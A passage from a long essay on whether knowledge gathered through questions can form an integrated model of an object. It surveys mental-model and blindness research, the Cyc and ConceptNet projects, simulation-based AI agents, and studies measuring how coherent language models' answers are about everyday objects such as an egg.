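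People counted as remembering the layout if they ranked the original and the rewording, in either order, above the other two. They did this for 88% of determinate descriptions but only 58% of indeterminate ones. They counted as remembering the wording if they ranked the original above the rewording, which they did for 68% of determinate descriptions and 88% of indeterminate ones. Mani and Johnson-Laird proposed that people remember a model when a description allows them to build one, and otherwise remember the sentences.

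Payne ran three similar experiments, with 49 students in all, and found no such reversal. In the experiment closest to the original, memory for the layout averaged 49% for determinate descriptions and 48% for indeterminate ones. Memory for the wording, which he scored more strictly, averaged 72% and 65%.

He suggested that people do build a model when they need one but later remember the steps they took to build it. In his third experiment, half of the original descriptions reappeared in the memory test with their sentences reordered, and he told the students to ignore the order. Reordering the sentences didn't change the layout, so anyone who remembered the layout should have coped easily. But memory for the layout fell to about the level of guessing (17%), from 57% to 17% for determinate descriptions and from 50% to 13% for indeterminate ones.

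Later experiments did find better memory for the layout of determinate descriptions, and they favoured a mixed account in which people remember something of both the model and the steps used to build it. For someone learning about an egg, remembering the steps may be good enough, because the standard of integration is whether they can rebuild the arrangement when a new question comes up.

### Maps from reading

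People can also build much larger models from words. Taylor and Tversky (1992), in *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, invented four places, including a town and a zoo, each with 11 to 15 landmarks. They wrote two descriptions of each place, one as a tour with landmarks on "your left" or "your right", and one from above with compass directions. Students read a description up to four times, without taking notes or drawing, then judged whether statements about the place were true and drew a map of it.

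In the first experiment, 30 students made an average of 1.31 errors per map, out of a possible 12.5, after reading a tour and 0.68 after reading a description from above. They were also good at judging statements that the text didn't contain. For example, the description of the town from above gives the positions of its roads and buildings but not what a driver would see. Its readers could still work out that someone driving from the Town Hall to the gas station would pass Maple Street on the right.

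The students responded faster to statements they had read than to ones they had to infer, so they apparently remembered some of the text as well. But when they had to infer the answer, it made no consistent difference whether the statement took the point of view they had read or the other one. The same was true in three more experiments. In one, each student read a single description without knowing they would have to draw a map, and still made fewer than two errors on average. In another, 14 students who studied the actual maps drew more accurate maps than the readers but judged the statements about as well overall.

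Someone with only a list of left and right turns would have to translate them into compass directions before answering, which should take longer. Taylor and Tversky therefore think that the students built a model independent of any point of view. They compare it to an architect's model of a town, which people can view from many sides but not all at once, and suggest that it may not resemble anything a person could visualise. If so, people can build a model of an object from words without forming a mental image of it.

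These descriptions were unusually well written, and the test came straight afterwards. Taylor and Tversky note that in an earlier experiment with long, poorly organised descriptions, readers made so many errors that they probably never formed a complete model. Their own students drew landmarks in roughly the order the text mentioned them, which fits Payne's idea that people rebuild a layout by retracing their steps.

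Even people who know a place firsthand don't always have one coherent model of it. Tversky, in *Cognitive Maps, Cognitive Collages, and Spatial Mental Models*, argues that people have coherent models of some simple or familiar places, but that much of their geographical knowledge is more like a collage, with systematic errors. For example, most people think Reno, Nevada, is east of San Diego, California, because Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is further west. So a few disconnected facts shouldn't count against someone who learned by asking unless they also count against people who learned by looking.

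The experiments suggest that people most easily combine the facts they are told when each new fact mentions something already in place and the facts together fit only one arrangement. This gives an asker an advantage over a reader, because the asker can choose the order. For example, an asker can start with an egg's shell and keep asking what lies immediately inside, adding each layer to the last. Hearing the 280 answers in random order, a person may never combine them.

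### What a description may leave out

Even a perfectly integrated description might not convey what something looks like. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke described a studious blind man who had tried hard to understand the names of colours with the help of books and friends. One day the man announced that he knew what scarlet was, and when a friend asked him to explain, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

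Locke used the story to argue that words can't supply a simple idea, such as that of a colour, to someone who lacks the relevant experience. But he thought words could supply complex ideas, so that someone who had seen all the colours but never a rainbow could understand the word "rainbow" perfectly from a description of its shape, size and order of colours. On this view, a sighted person could learn what an egg looks like by asking, just as a zoo visitor can recognize a beaver from a description.

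Locke's friend William Molyneux asked whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which by looking if he gained his sight. Both Molyneux and Locke thought he could not.

In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues reported a test with five children in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind or nearly blind from birth until they had surgery. Soon after the operation, each child examined one of 20 block-like shapes and then had to pick it out from a pair. They chose correctly 98% of the time when they felt both the shape and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the shape and then picked it out by sight, they scored 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some did much better at this a few days later, without training on the task.

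The 92% suggests that the children could see the shapes well enough to tell them apart. The philosopher John Schwenkler replied that they may have matched simpler visual features without seeing the objects as solid shapes. If the result holds, someone can know a shape well and still fail to recognize it through a new sense. The children knew the shape from handling it, so this failure isn't evidence that they lacked a model of it. By the same reasoning, an asker who doesn't recognize an egg at first sight may still have an adequate model of how its parts fit together. The asker may need very little experience to connect that model to what an egg looks like.

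In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a woman named Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts aren't physical, though he later changed his mind.

Two replies to Jackson deny that Mary lacked a fact. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argue that when she sees red, she gains the abilities to recognize, remember and imagine it. Earl Conee argues that she becomes acquainted with the experience of red, much as someone who knows all about a city becomes acquainted with it by visiting. If either reply is right, Mary had already asked every question that has an answer before she saw red. Someone who thinks questions are enough could accept this and still say that she understood tomatoes,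 but if the standard is recognition, her knowledge was incomplete.

Mary would learn less from seeing an egg. She has seen white objects and curved ones, so the outside of a boiled white egg would look much as she expected, but the yellow of the yolk would be new to her.

### Animals nobody has shown you

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* points out that people born blind talk much like sighted people and appear to know the same things, which seems to contradict Aristotle's view that nobody can think without mental images. Their knowledge of what things look like is the closest real example of what someone could learn by asking about an object without seeing it.

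Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups of 20 and 35. Participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted participants alike judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. A cow outweighs most bears, so the sighted participants may not have had the better model.

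Kim and colleagues also tested whether the blind participants had simply remembered what sighted people told them. If so, they should have done best on the features that are easiest to describe. Sighted people who were asked to describe the animals found colour the easiest feature to put into words, but the blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour.

The pattern of disagreements suggested that blind people were working out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and wings. But knowing that an animal is a bear isn't enough to infer its colour, since bears can be black, brown or white. So the blind participants did well when they could infer the answer from other knowledge, and worse when they had to remember a separate fact.

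Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) did not accept this explanation. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, they argued that people could pick up visual knowledge from statistical patterns in language. Words for similar things tend to appear in similar contexts, so a listener might learn that lions have fur and not feathers because people talk about lions much as they talk about other furry things. In reply to another letter, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) argued that the way people learn from language is very different from tracking which words occur together.

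The two explanations are compatible. A listener could learn from patterns in speech that bats are mammals and then infer that they have fur. Texts contain enough information to predict people's judgments, but this doesn't show that people get the information from patterns in language. On either explanation, blind people learn about appearance without anyone describing every animal to them. Bedny remarks in Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019) that city dwellers, sighted or blind, don't really need to know about wild animals but learn about them as part of their culture.

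Blind and sighted people still differ in how they think about some things. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, their similarity judgements differed more for pairs of birds or mammals, such as a crow and a dove, than for pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay. Blind people's different judgements aren't necessarily worse, since sighted city dwellers tend to compare animals by appearance, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that the two groups shared substantial knowledge but that blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals.

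None of these people learned about the world from words alone. They had touched fur and feathers and felt the difference between large and small objects. They could understand "An elephant is taller than a person" because they knew how tall a person is. Their success is good evidence that people can learn about unfamiliar objects from descriptions once they have some experience to build on, but it can't show that someone could do so without any experience. Colour is a stricter test, because a person blind from birth has never experienced it.

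### Knowing about colours without seeing them

Blind people can learn that strawberries are red, but this might remain an isolated fact. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. They may have had no reason to, since colour doesn't help much in finding a tomato by touch. Still, their knowledge of colour is a good example of something people can recall but don't apply.

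Bedny, Kim and colleagues later found that blind people know much more about colour than such facts. Rosen, in *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, describes their 2021 study, in which they asked people what colour various things are, why they are that colour, and how likely two things of the same kind are to match. Blind participants sometimes disagreed with sighted ones about the colour itself, but the two groups reasoned alike about the other two questions. Both groups expected two bananas to match because of what bananas are, and two stop signs to match because the colour serves a purpose, but they didn't expect two cars to match. They also reasoned this way about imaginary objects, for which nobody could have told them the answers. Blind people therefore have something like Murphy and Medin's theories about colour, even when they get individual facts wrong.

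People who have been blind from an early age can also learn how colours are related. In 1978, Gloria Marmor asked such people to judge how similar colours are, and their answers produced an arrangement much like the colour wheel. Knowing this arrangement meets the standard of integration, because it lets someone work out that orange is more like red than like green without having heard that comparison.

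But the relations don't show how any of the colours looks. Suppose a blind person has learned only which colours are neighbours on a simplified wheel of six evenly spaced colours (red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple). If she gained her sight and saw six unlabelled patches, she could arrange them in a ring by similarity, but there would be 12 ways to match the names to the patches, because any of the six could be red and the names could run in either direction. The real colours are less symmetrical, and a fact such as "yellow is lighter than blue" would rule out some of the 12.

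If she picks up a tomato, which she recognizes by touch, she can see which patch is red, leaving two possibilities. If she then picks up a lemon, she can see which patch is yellow, leaving one. She can then name the other four colours without any help. So an asker who knows how things relate to each other may need to link only a couple of them to experience to recognize the rest.

Before she saw the tomato, however, she presumably couldn't have imagined red. David Hume thought that, as an exception, someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. If he was right, a description such as "halfway between these two blues" can convey how a colour looks, but only to someone who has seen the two blues.

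## What happened when machines were built from questions and answers?

The people in those experiments had handled objects for years before anyone described a scene or an animal to them. Computers have no such experience. Since the 1980s, several projects have tried to give computers common sense by supplying statements about everyday life one at a time.

### Cyc

The largest of these projects is Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later continued at his own company, Cycorp. Lenat was interested mainly in what encyclopedia writers assume readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

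Lenat (1995) gave examples of sentences that require this kind of knowledge to understand. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat thought statistics about words couldn't determine what such pronouns refer to, though language models trained on text now interpret most of these sentences correctly.

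Lenat's staff found much of the missing knowledge by asking questions. They took a passage, worked out what a reader needed to know to understand it, and wrote this down in a formal, logic-based language. Then they tested Cyc with questions and added whatever it lacked. An inference engine, software that draws conclusions from stored statements, could combine the new entries with the old ones.

In one of Lenat's favourite demonstrations, Cyc searched for photographs by their captions. A request for someone smiling could find "a man helping his daughter take her first steps", although the caption doesn't mention a smile. Cyc had rules that parents love their children, that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone, and that happy people smile. Nobody had entered the answer, so Cyc had to integrate these rules to find it, which a notebook of separate facts can't do.

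Cyc can also hold statements that seem to contradict each other. Shawn Stoffer's student paper *CYC* (2000) gives the example of "Dracula is a vampire" and "there are no vampires." Cyc's designers handled this by assigning statements to contexts, so the first can be true in a novel and the second in real life.

A language that can express all this makes inference slow. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". All Swedes have the same king but not the same mother, and a simple network of links between words would miss the difference. Richer logics can express it, but a general method of drawing conclusions from them takes far too long. To speed this up, Cycorp added many specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one type of problem.

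By 1995, according to Lenat, Cyc had taken 100 person-years of work. It had about 100,000 concepts and a million statements entered by hand, and it had inferred and stored millions more. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or almost $7 per assertion.

### Bread, drink and hunger

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, went to see Cyc in 1994 with a long list of questions. In one that Stoffer quotes, he planned to ask how much taller Tom is than Harry if Tom is three inches taller than Dick and Dick is two inches taller than Harry, and whether Tom could be taller than himself. Pratt never got to put the list to Cyc, so these questions don't count as failures.

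Pratt found gaps in what Cyc contained, according to Hal Finney's summary of his account of the visit in a 2001 mailing-list message. Cyc contained the fact that bread is food, but not that bread isn't a drink. It could connect a lack of food with hunger, and it contained the fact that people can die of starvation, but nothing linked hunger to starvation. It contained the fact that the Earth has an atmosphere, but not that the sky is blue.

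Some of the missing facts, such as the colour of the sky, would have answered few other questions. But the rule that food and drink are normally different things would have answered many at once. If Cyc contained 1,000 foods and 200 drinks, it could have used that rule to infer 1,200 answers, one for each item, because no food would be a drink and no drink would be a food.

But if a rule is only "normally" true, someone has to decide whether it applies to soup. Lenat and Marcus accept that most of what people know is true only by default. They point out that even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must have exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people. So a rule that joins many facts may need a list of exceptions, which someone also has to think of.

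Finney had the impression that only a few of Cyc's facts had powerful consequences and that most led to little. But he discussed a 1998 Pentagon test in which teams gave their systems 300 pages of difficult material and then had to answer complicated strategic questions about it. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than all the other systems put together. Finney thought both results made sense because Cyc was good at combining facts in an area its staff had covered carefully, but common sense involves far more than 300 pages of material.

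### The owl and the encyclopedia

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought there was a more basic problem than gaps. In "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991), he reviewed a paper in which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, argued that intelligence depends mainly on knowing a great deal. Smith complained that they went straight from this broad intuition to detailed engineering, skipping the hard questions about what knowledge is and how a representation comes to mean anything.

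He objected that meaning depends on use and circumstances. "The eggs are ready", for example, means one thing from a cook and another from a farmer loading a van. He also thought intelligence requires taking part in the world, whereas a store of statements has meaning only through the people who use it.

Pratt's visit doesn't settle whether Smith was right. Someone could have typed in the link between hunger and starvation the next morning, but that wouldn't have answered Smith's second objection, which is about grounding. His first objection is easier to answer, and Cyc's contexts are an attempt to do so. Lenat and Marcus also include reasoning about context among the 16 abilities they think a trustworthy AI needs.

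Their list also includes being "sufficiently" embodied, meaning able to see, move and handle things as well as a job requires. They say many jobs require little or none of this. That is a fair answer if the job is to search a hospital's records, but a weaker one if the question is whether Cyc understands what a patient is. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a job of this kind, a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find suitable patients for clinical studies and give the reasoning behind each choice.

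Lenat and Feigenbaum had defended their project as an experiment because, they argued, nobody understood intelligence well enough to predict the result from first principles. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading and doing its own research. Liu concludes that this never happened. Outsiders have found Cyc hard to judge because it is a closed commercial system, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may be one reason it had so little influence on other researchers.

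Lenat died in August 2023, a month after the date on a paper he wrote with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising language models. In it, they argue that language models produce plausible answers instead of reasoning to correct ones. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. This failure is surprisingly similar to the gap between hunger and starvation that Pratt found in Cyc.

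They proposed combining the two kinds of system. A language model could suggest new statements for Cyc, and Cyc could reject false ones, draw conclusions and show where each one came from. Some researchers still want a resource like Cyc that anyone can use. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) calls the lack of a general, verifiable source of knowledge a critical deficiency.

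### Common sense from volunteers

Other projects tried to collect common sense more cheaply by asking the public. Open Mind Common Sense, which Push Singh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened to visitors in 2000, asked people to complete sentences such as "A knife is used for…". More than 15,000 people contributed over a million statements in English.

Software then turned many of these statements into a network called ConceptNet, in which labelled links connect words and phrases. Wikipedia's *Commonsense knowledge (artificial intelligence)* lists the types of link it had as of 2012, including "is a", "part of", "made of", "used for" and "causes". A volunteer could use these to record that a yolk is part of an egg. But the list has no link for "surrounds" or "above", so the network had no precise way to record the answers to most questions about an egg's layout.

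A later program called AnalogySpace used ConceptNet to suggest answers to some questions that nobody had asked. It looked for patterns across the whole network and predicted likely facts about one thing from facts about similar things, much as the odd-one-out embedding did. Open Mind Common Sense wound down in the 2010s, but ConceptNet is still freely available, and researchers have combined it with dictionaries and word statistics.

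Mindpixel, which Chris McKinstry started in 2000, came even closer to a bare list of answers. Volunteers wrote statements that were supposed to be plainly true or false, and had to judge other people's statements before each submission. The project collected more than a million statements and recorded how far people agreed on each. McKinstry hoped to train a neural network on them to answer new questions as an average person would, but the project stopped in 2005 and he died the following year.

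Without that network, Mindpixel could do nothing with an unasked question. McKinstry, Rick Dale and Michael Spivey (2008) did find a use for its statements in a psychology experiment. They had people answer yes/no questions by moving a computer mouse, and found that the mouse took a less direct path to the answer when the truth of a statement was less certain.

The 20Q game was the most successful at its own task. Robin Burgener, a Canadian programmer, began it in 1988, put it online in the 1990s and licensed it for a handheld toy. It plays Twenty Questions using a table of objects and questions, where each cell holds a number reflecting how players have answered that question about that object. The program scores every object against the player's answers instead of eliminating objects, so a single wrong answer doesn't necessarily ruin the game. Its makers claimed that it guessed correctly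 within twenty questions about 80% of the time.

Players taught 20Q as they played, because their answers adjusted the numbers in its table. The game could therefore learn that an egg is usually white or brown without anyone deliberately entering it. It could also use an object's known answers to choose a good next question. But it could not infer what happens to an egg that rolls off a counter. It had an answer only if that question was already in its table and enough players had answered it.

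### Asking a simulation

Some systems from 2026 put their questions to a model that they have built for the purpose. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the World*, gave an AI agent a video, a set of questions about it and a physics simulator. The agent is based on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that takes in video and text, and it works roughly as follows:

1. It uses vision tools to outline the relevant objects and track their movements.
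2. It decides whether to represent each object as a rigid body, soft body, cloth, rope or fluid, and builds the scene in the simulator.
3. It fits quantities that the video doesn't show directly, such as how bouncy a ball is.
4. If the simulated motion still doesn't match the video, it revises the scene. In one case it replaced a rigid body with a soft one after seeing the object deform.
5. It then fixes the model and runs experiments on it to answer the questions.

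For example, a question about a billiards video might be what would have happened without the brown ball. To answer it, the agent removes that ball from a copy of the scene, runs the simulation and checks which balls collide.

Step 3 also works by trial and error. The program tries many values for a quantity, runs the simulation with each, and keeps the values whose results are closest to the video. It then moves its guess towards their average:

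new guess = α × old guess + (1 − α) × average of the best values.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the old guess keeps in each update. If the old guess for friction is 0.5, the best values average 0.3 and α is 0.25, the new guess is 0.35. The program then tries more values around 0.35 and repeats the process.

Zeng and colleagues tested the agent on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects, and ContPhy, which includes fluids, ropes and cloth. They also used 60 real videos of billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if something had been different.

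| Questions | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.5 | Agent with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, all | 34.3% | 67.2% | 80.8% |
| CLEVRER, counterfactual | 16.6% | 51.3% | 75.2% |
| ContPhy, all | 42.5% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| ContPhy, counterfactual | 23.2% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Real videos | 33.3% | 43.3% | 71.7% |

The fairest comparison is with Gemini 3 Flash, since the agent uses the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better than the agent with its simulator on ContPhy's counterfactual questions, even though it saw only eight frames of each video. This may be because fluids and cloth are harder to simulate from a video than solid objects.

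Like the rules for Turing's wheel, a simulation doesn't need a stored answer for each question. Answers from the same model also tend to be consistent with one another, even when they are wrong. If the simulation uses the wrong value for friction, every answer that depends on friction may be wrong, and comparing the answers may not reveal the mistake.

Cyc also computes answers, but it derives them from general rules. It can explain that people get hungry without food, but it would need a great many rules to predict where a particular ball will stop. The simulator can predict where the ball will stop but can't explain hunger. It is also limited in simulating an egg, because its list of materials doesn't include a solid shell that breaks and lets a fluid out.

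*Asking the World* also doesn't show that a machine can build a model from answers alone. The agent watches the video, and people wrote the laws of motion into the simulator beforehand. The agent sees the questions before it builds the scene, so it can leave out whatever they don't require. Answering a later question about something it left out would need a new model.

### Asking what is missing

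A single run of a simulation doesn't show which parts of the model are guesses. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents ask the model directly which parts are uncertain. In one test, an agent has to find objects in a simulated home. If a mug could be in any of ten cupboards, the model first gives each a probability of one tenth. When the agent finds no mug in one cupboard, the model sets that probability to zero and raises the others to one ninth. The agent can ask the model where the mug might be before deciding where to look.

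The agents performed better with these probabilities when they couldn't see everything, though Kumar and colleagues wrote the models by hand for each game. They also cite work by Qian and others in which agents with a perfect simulator often failed to use it, misread its results or did worse when they had to use it. So an agent can have an accurate model without knowing what to ask it.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) deals with an earlier step, deciding which things a model should represent at all. In the system it describes, a language model proposes new symbols for a planning model, such as a property that objects can have or an action and its effects. The system then sets itself problems to test each proposal. Some test whether it can reach goals it couldn't reach before, and others test whether it can still do what the old model allowed. A second component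 tries to carry out the plans and reports which ones worked.

A proposal σ gets the score

V(σ) = q × Σ [p(g | M + σ) − p(g | M)] − λc.

Here q estimates how likely the proposal is to be valid. The sum covers test goals g that the system can't currently reach but might reach with the proposal, and p is the success rate with and without the proposal added to the model M. The last term is a penalty c for making the model bigger, weighted by λ. The system accepts a proposal only if the score is above zero and the successes are reliable.

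Suppose adding "hard-boiled" to a kitchen robot's model would raise its success at two new goals, such as packing an egg for lunch without leaks, from 0 to 0.7 and from 0 to 0.5. If q is 0.9 and the penalty for adding a property is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.88. "Brown-shelled" helps with neither goal and scores −0.2, so the robot leaves it out. L∗ also added a hard-boiled state when the answers required one, but it started with a complete list of possible inputs and outputs.

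Dai and colleagues compared their system with three others on planning tasks. Theirs built smaller libraries of symbols that worked better on new tasks, but it lost both advantages when they removed the scoring method. The scoring method is a practical way to decide which properties matter. It is closer to Goodman's view than to Lewis's because the weights depend on what the agent is trying to do.

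People may choose what to represent in a similar way. In another experiment by the same researchers, 70 people tried to discover how imaginary flasks affected one another, and could observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose medium detail most often (43% of the time). Those who used it more reached slightly more of their goals, while those who preferred fine detail reached fewer. These correlations were weak and don't prove that the choice of detail caused the difference.

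### Too few facts, or too little structure?

Cyc's history alone can't show which problem was bigger. Finney puts its size in 1994 at half a million rules. By Liu's count, it then grew about sixtyfold without the expected breakthrough, which suggests that more entries weren't enough. But the number of entries is a poor measure of how much information a system contains. Shortly before Pratt's visit, Cyc's staff had cut the database to a quarter of its size by removing redundant statements, presumably without losing much.

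Zeng and colleagues' experiments separate the two explanations better, although only for simple physics. On smaller sets of 100 scenes each, they compared four versions of their system:

| Version | CLEVRER | ContPhy |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Video plus measurements of the objects and their movements | 42.1% | 51.4% |
| A simulation, built and run once | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| A simulation that the agent can revise and test further | 82.3% | 68.0% |

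The measurements in the second version, which are much like stored facts, helped only a little. Turning them into a simulation the agent could run helped far more, especially with collisions. But the simulator also needed the right facts. When random guessing replaced the method of fitting quantities, with the same number of simulations, accuracy on CLEVRER fell from 82.8% to 43.5%, about the same as with the measurements and no simulation.

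I think Cyc also lacked both facts and structure, and that the most damaging gaps were facts that would have connected others. Adding those facts is slow because everyday life can't be derived from a short list of laws. A few equations cover every collision on a billiard table, but nobody has equations for hunger, so Lenat's staff had to write the rules about it one at a time.

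## Do a language model's answers about one object fit together?

A language model learns any link it has between hunger and starvation, or between a shell and a yolk, by training to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, rather than from rules someone wrote. It can answer almost any question about an egg, so it is the closest real example of the asker with a full notebook. The standard of integration also requires coherence, which means that a system's answers about one thing agree across questions and ways of asking them.

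Some models contradict themselves far more than others. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme like "shape" and "keep"). In a separate query, they showed each model what it had produced and asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o's second answer conflicted with its first in about 32% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The rates were about 1.5% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which both write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash answers straight away and had a rate under 5%.

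Newer models have since replaced all nine, so there is no reason to treat frequent self-contradiction as a fixed property of language models. Slant rhymes aren't physical objects, but two other studies tested coherence directly on everyday objects. They used models available in 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date. Their methods are still useful because they show how differently people can measure whether answers fit together.

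### A hundred everyday things

The questions about the egg's layout belong to a larger test. Gu and colleagues chose 100 things that a child would know, such as a tree, a flashlight and a coffee maker. Three people drew each one as a diagram, with its parts in circles and labelled arrows for the relations between them. The 300 diagrams contained 2,752 relations, and a program worked out what else had to be true or false. For example, if someone had drawn a tree's trunk above its roots, then "the roots are below the trunk" is true and "the trunk is below the roots" is false. This gave 11,720 statements, 59% of them true and the rest false.

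In December 2022 the researchers asked a version of GPT-3 true/false questions, and also tested Macaw, a smaller model built for answering questions. GPT-3 got 53.8% right and Macaw 59.5%. Answering "true" every time would have scored 59%.

Gu and colleagues measured coherence by using four if-then rules to check each model's answers against one another, without using the correct answers. They checked a rule whenever a model accepted its "if" part, and the model broke the rule if it didn't also accept the "then" part.

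| Rule | Example | GPT-3 broke it | Macaw broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If the shell is next to the membrane, the membrane is next to the shell | 66% | 30% |
| Asymmetry | If the shell surrounds the yolk, the yolk doesn't surround the shell | 23% | 65% |
| Inverse | If the yolk is below the air cell, the air cell is above the yolk | 71% | 34% |
| Transitivity | If the shell surrounds the white and the white surrounds the yolk, the shell surrounds the yolk | 32% | 10% |
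| All checks together | | 43% | 19% |

Macaw's overall figure makes it look more consistent than it was, because three quarters of its checks were for transitivity, the rule it broke least often. Giving the four rules equal weight raises its figure to 35% and GPT-3's to 48%. Macaw accepted 58% of all statements. A model that did so at random would break the asymmetry rule about 58% of the time, so Macaw's 65% is no better than chance. Macaw seems to have responded mainly to which parts a statement mentioned and hardly at all to their order.

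GPT-3 erred the other way and accepted only 13% of statements. It rejected both the statement that a tree's trunk is above its roots and the statement that the trunk is below them. These answers are consistent with each other, but they don't describe a tree. A model that rejected every statement would break none of the four rules and still get 41% of the answers right. So a low rate of contradiction means little unless the model also accepts enough statements to specify how the parts are arranged.

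Both models did better on "part of" than on relations such as "above" and "behind", which writers seldom mention because readers already know, for example, that a tree's trunk is above its roots.

The people who drew the diagrams rarely contradicted one another, with 80 conflicts among the 11,720 statements. But each person could see the whole diagram while drawing it, and the program filled in the rest, whereas the models judged one statement at a time. The study therefore doesn't show how coherent a person's answers would be to 280 separate questions about an egg.

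### Repairing the egg

Gu and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers coherent after the fact. GPT-3 had accepted both "the shell surrounds the yolk" and "the yolk surrounds the shell", and at least one of these had to go. Their method works as follows:

1. Ask the model about every relation between every pair of parts, and record its confidence in each statement. This is the probability it gives to "true", divided by its total probability for "true" and "false".
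2. Exclude every combination of answers that breaks any of the four rules.
3. From the combinations that remain, choose the one that best fits the model's confidence.

Computer scientists call this a maximum satisfiability problem, and standard programs can solve it. The table shows an example with three parts of the egg, one relation and invented confidences. A simple measure of fit adds up the confidence of every statement marked true and one minus the confidence of every statement marked false.

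| Statement | Confidence | Model's answer | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shell surrounds the white | 0.8 | True | True |
| The white surrounds the shell | 0.6 | True | False |
| The white surrounds the yolk | 0.7 | True | True |
| The yolk surrounds the white | 0.3 | False | False |
| The shell surrounds the yolk | 0.6 | True | True |
| The yolk surrounds the shell | 0.7 | True | False |

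Of the 19 patterns that obey both asymmetry and transitivity, the correct one fits best, with a score of 3.5. The model was more confident that the yolk surrounds the shell than the reverse. Comparing those two statements alone would have selected the wrong one, but the answers about the egg white outweighed that error.

The method can also produce answers that are consistent but wrong. If the model's confidence that the shell surrounds the white were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the best fit would be an egg with the white outside, the yolk within it and the shell at the centre. That pattern obeys every rule on the list, and it would score 3.5, compared with 3.3 for the correct one.

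The repair raised GPT-3's accuracy to 70.3% and Macaw's to 79.3%, and neither model's repaired answers broke any of the rules. Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers made the answer key. They derived four answers from each arrow marked "above": the statement itself, its reversal (false), and the two matching statements about "below". An unaided model had to get all four right separately, but after the repair, correcting one usually corrects others. The improvement is real, since the rules are true of eggs, but it depends on far fewer than 11,720 independent facts, even though the models were tested on that many statements.

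Whether the added step counts as integration is debatable, and depends on whether we are assessing the language model alone or the model combined with the solver. The combination does more than a list can, because its repaired answer about the shell and the yolk depends on answers about the white, and its rules could have supplied that answer if nobody had asked about the shell and the yolk. But people wrote those rules, as they did for Cyc. The language model itself is unchanged, so GPT-3 would have gone on accepting both statements. Zhang and colleagues, who are willing to treat a person with a notebook as a single subject of understanding, could give the combination credit that they would deny to GPT-3 alone.

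A reasoning model may do some of this work itself by writing out a definition and checking an example against it before answering. That could be one reason o3-mini contradicted itself so rarely.

### The same things, asked about in three ways

A person with one conception of a snake should draw on it whatever the task. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They compared three tasks:

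- listing the features of each thing, after which others check every feature against every thing
- choosing which of two things is closer in meaning to a third
- rating how similar two things are, from 1 to 7.

The researchers used the answers to each task to build a three-dimensional embedding of the 30 things. They then turned and resized one task's embedding to fit another's as well as possible, and measured how closely the two matched. A score of 100% would mean the two had exactly the same shape.

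| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

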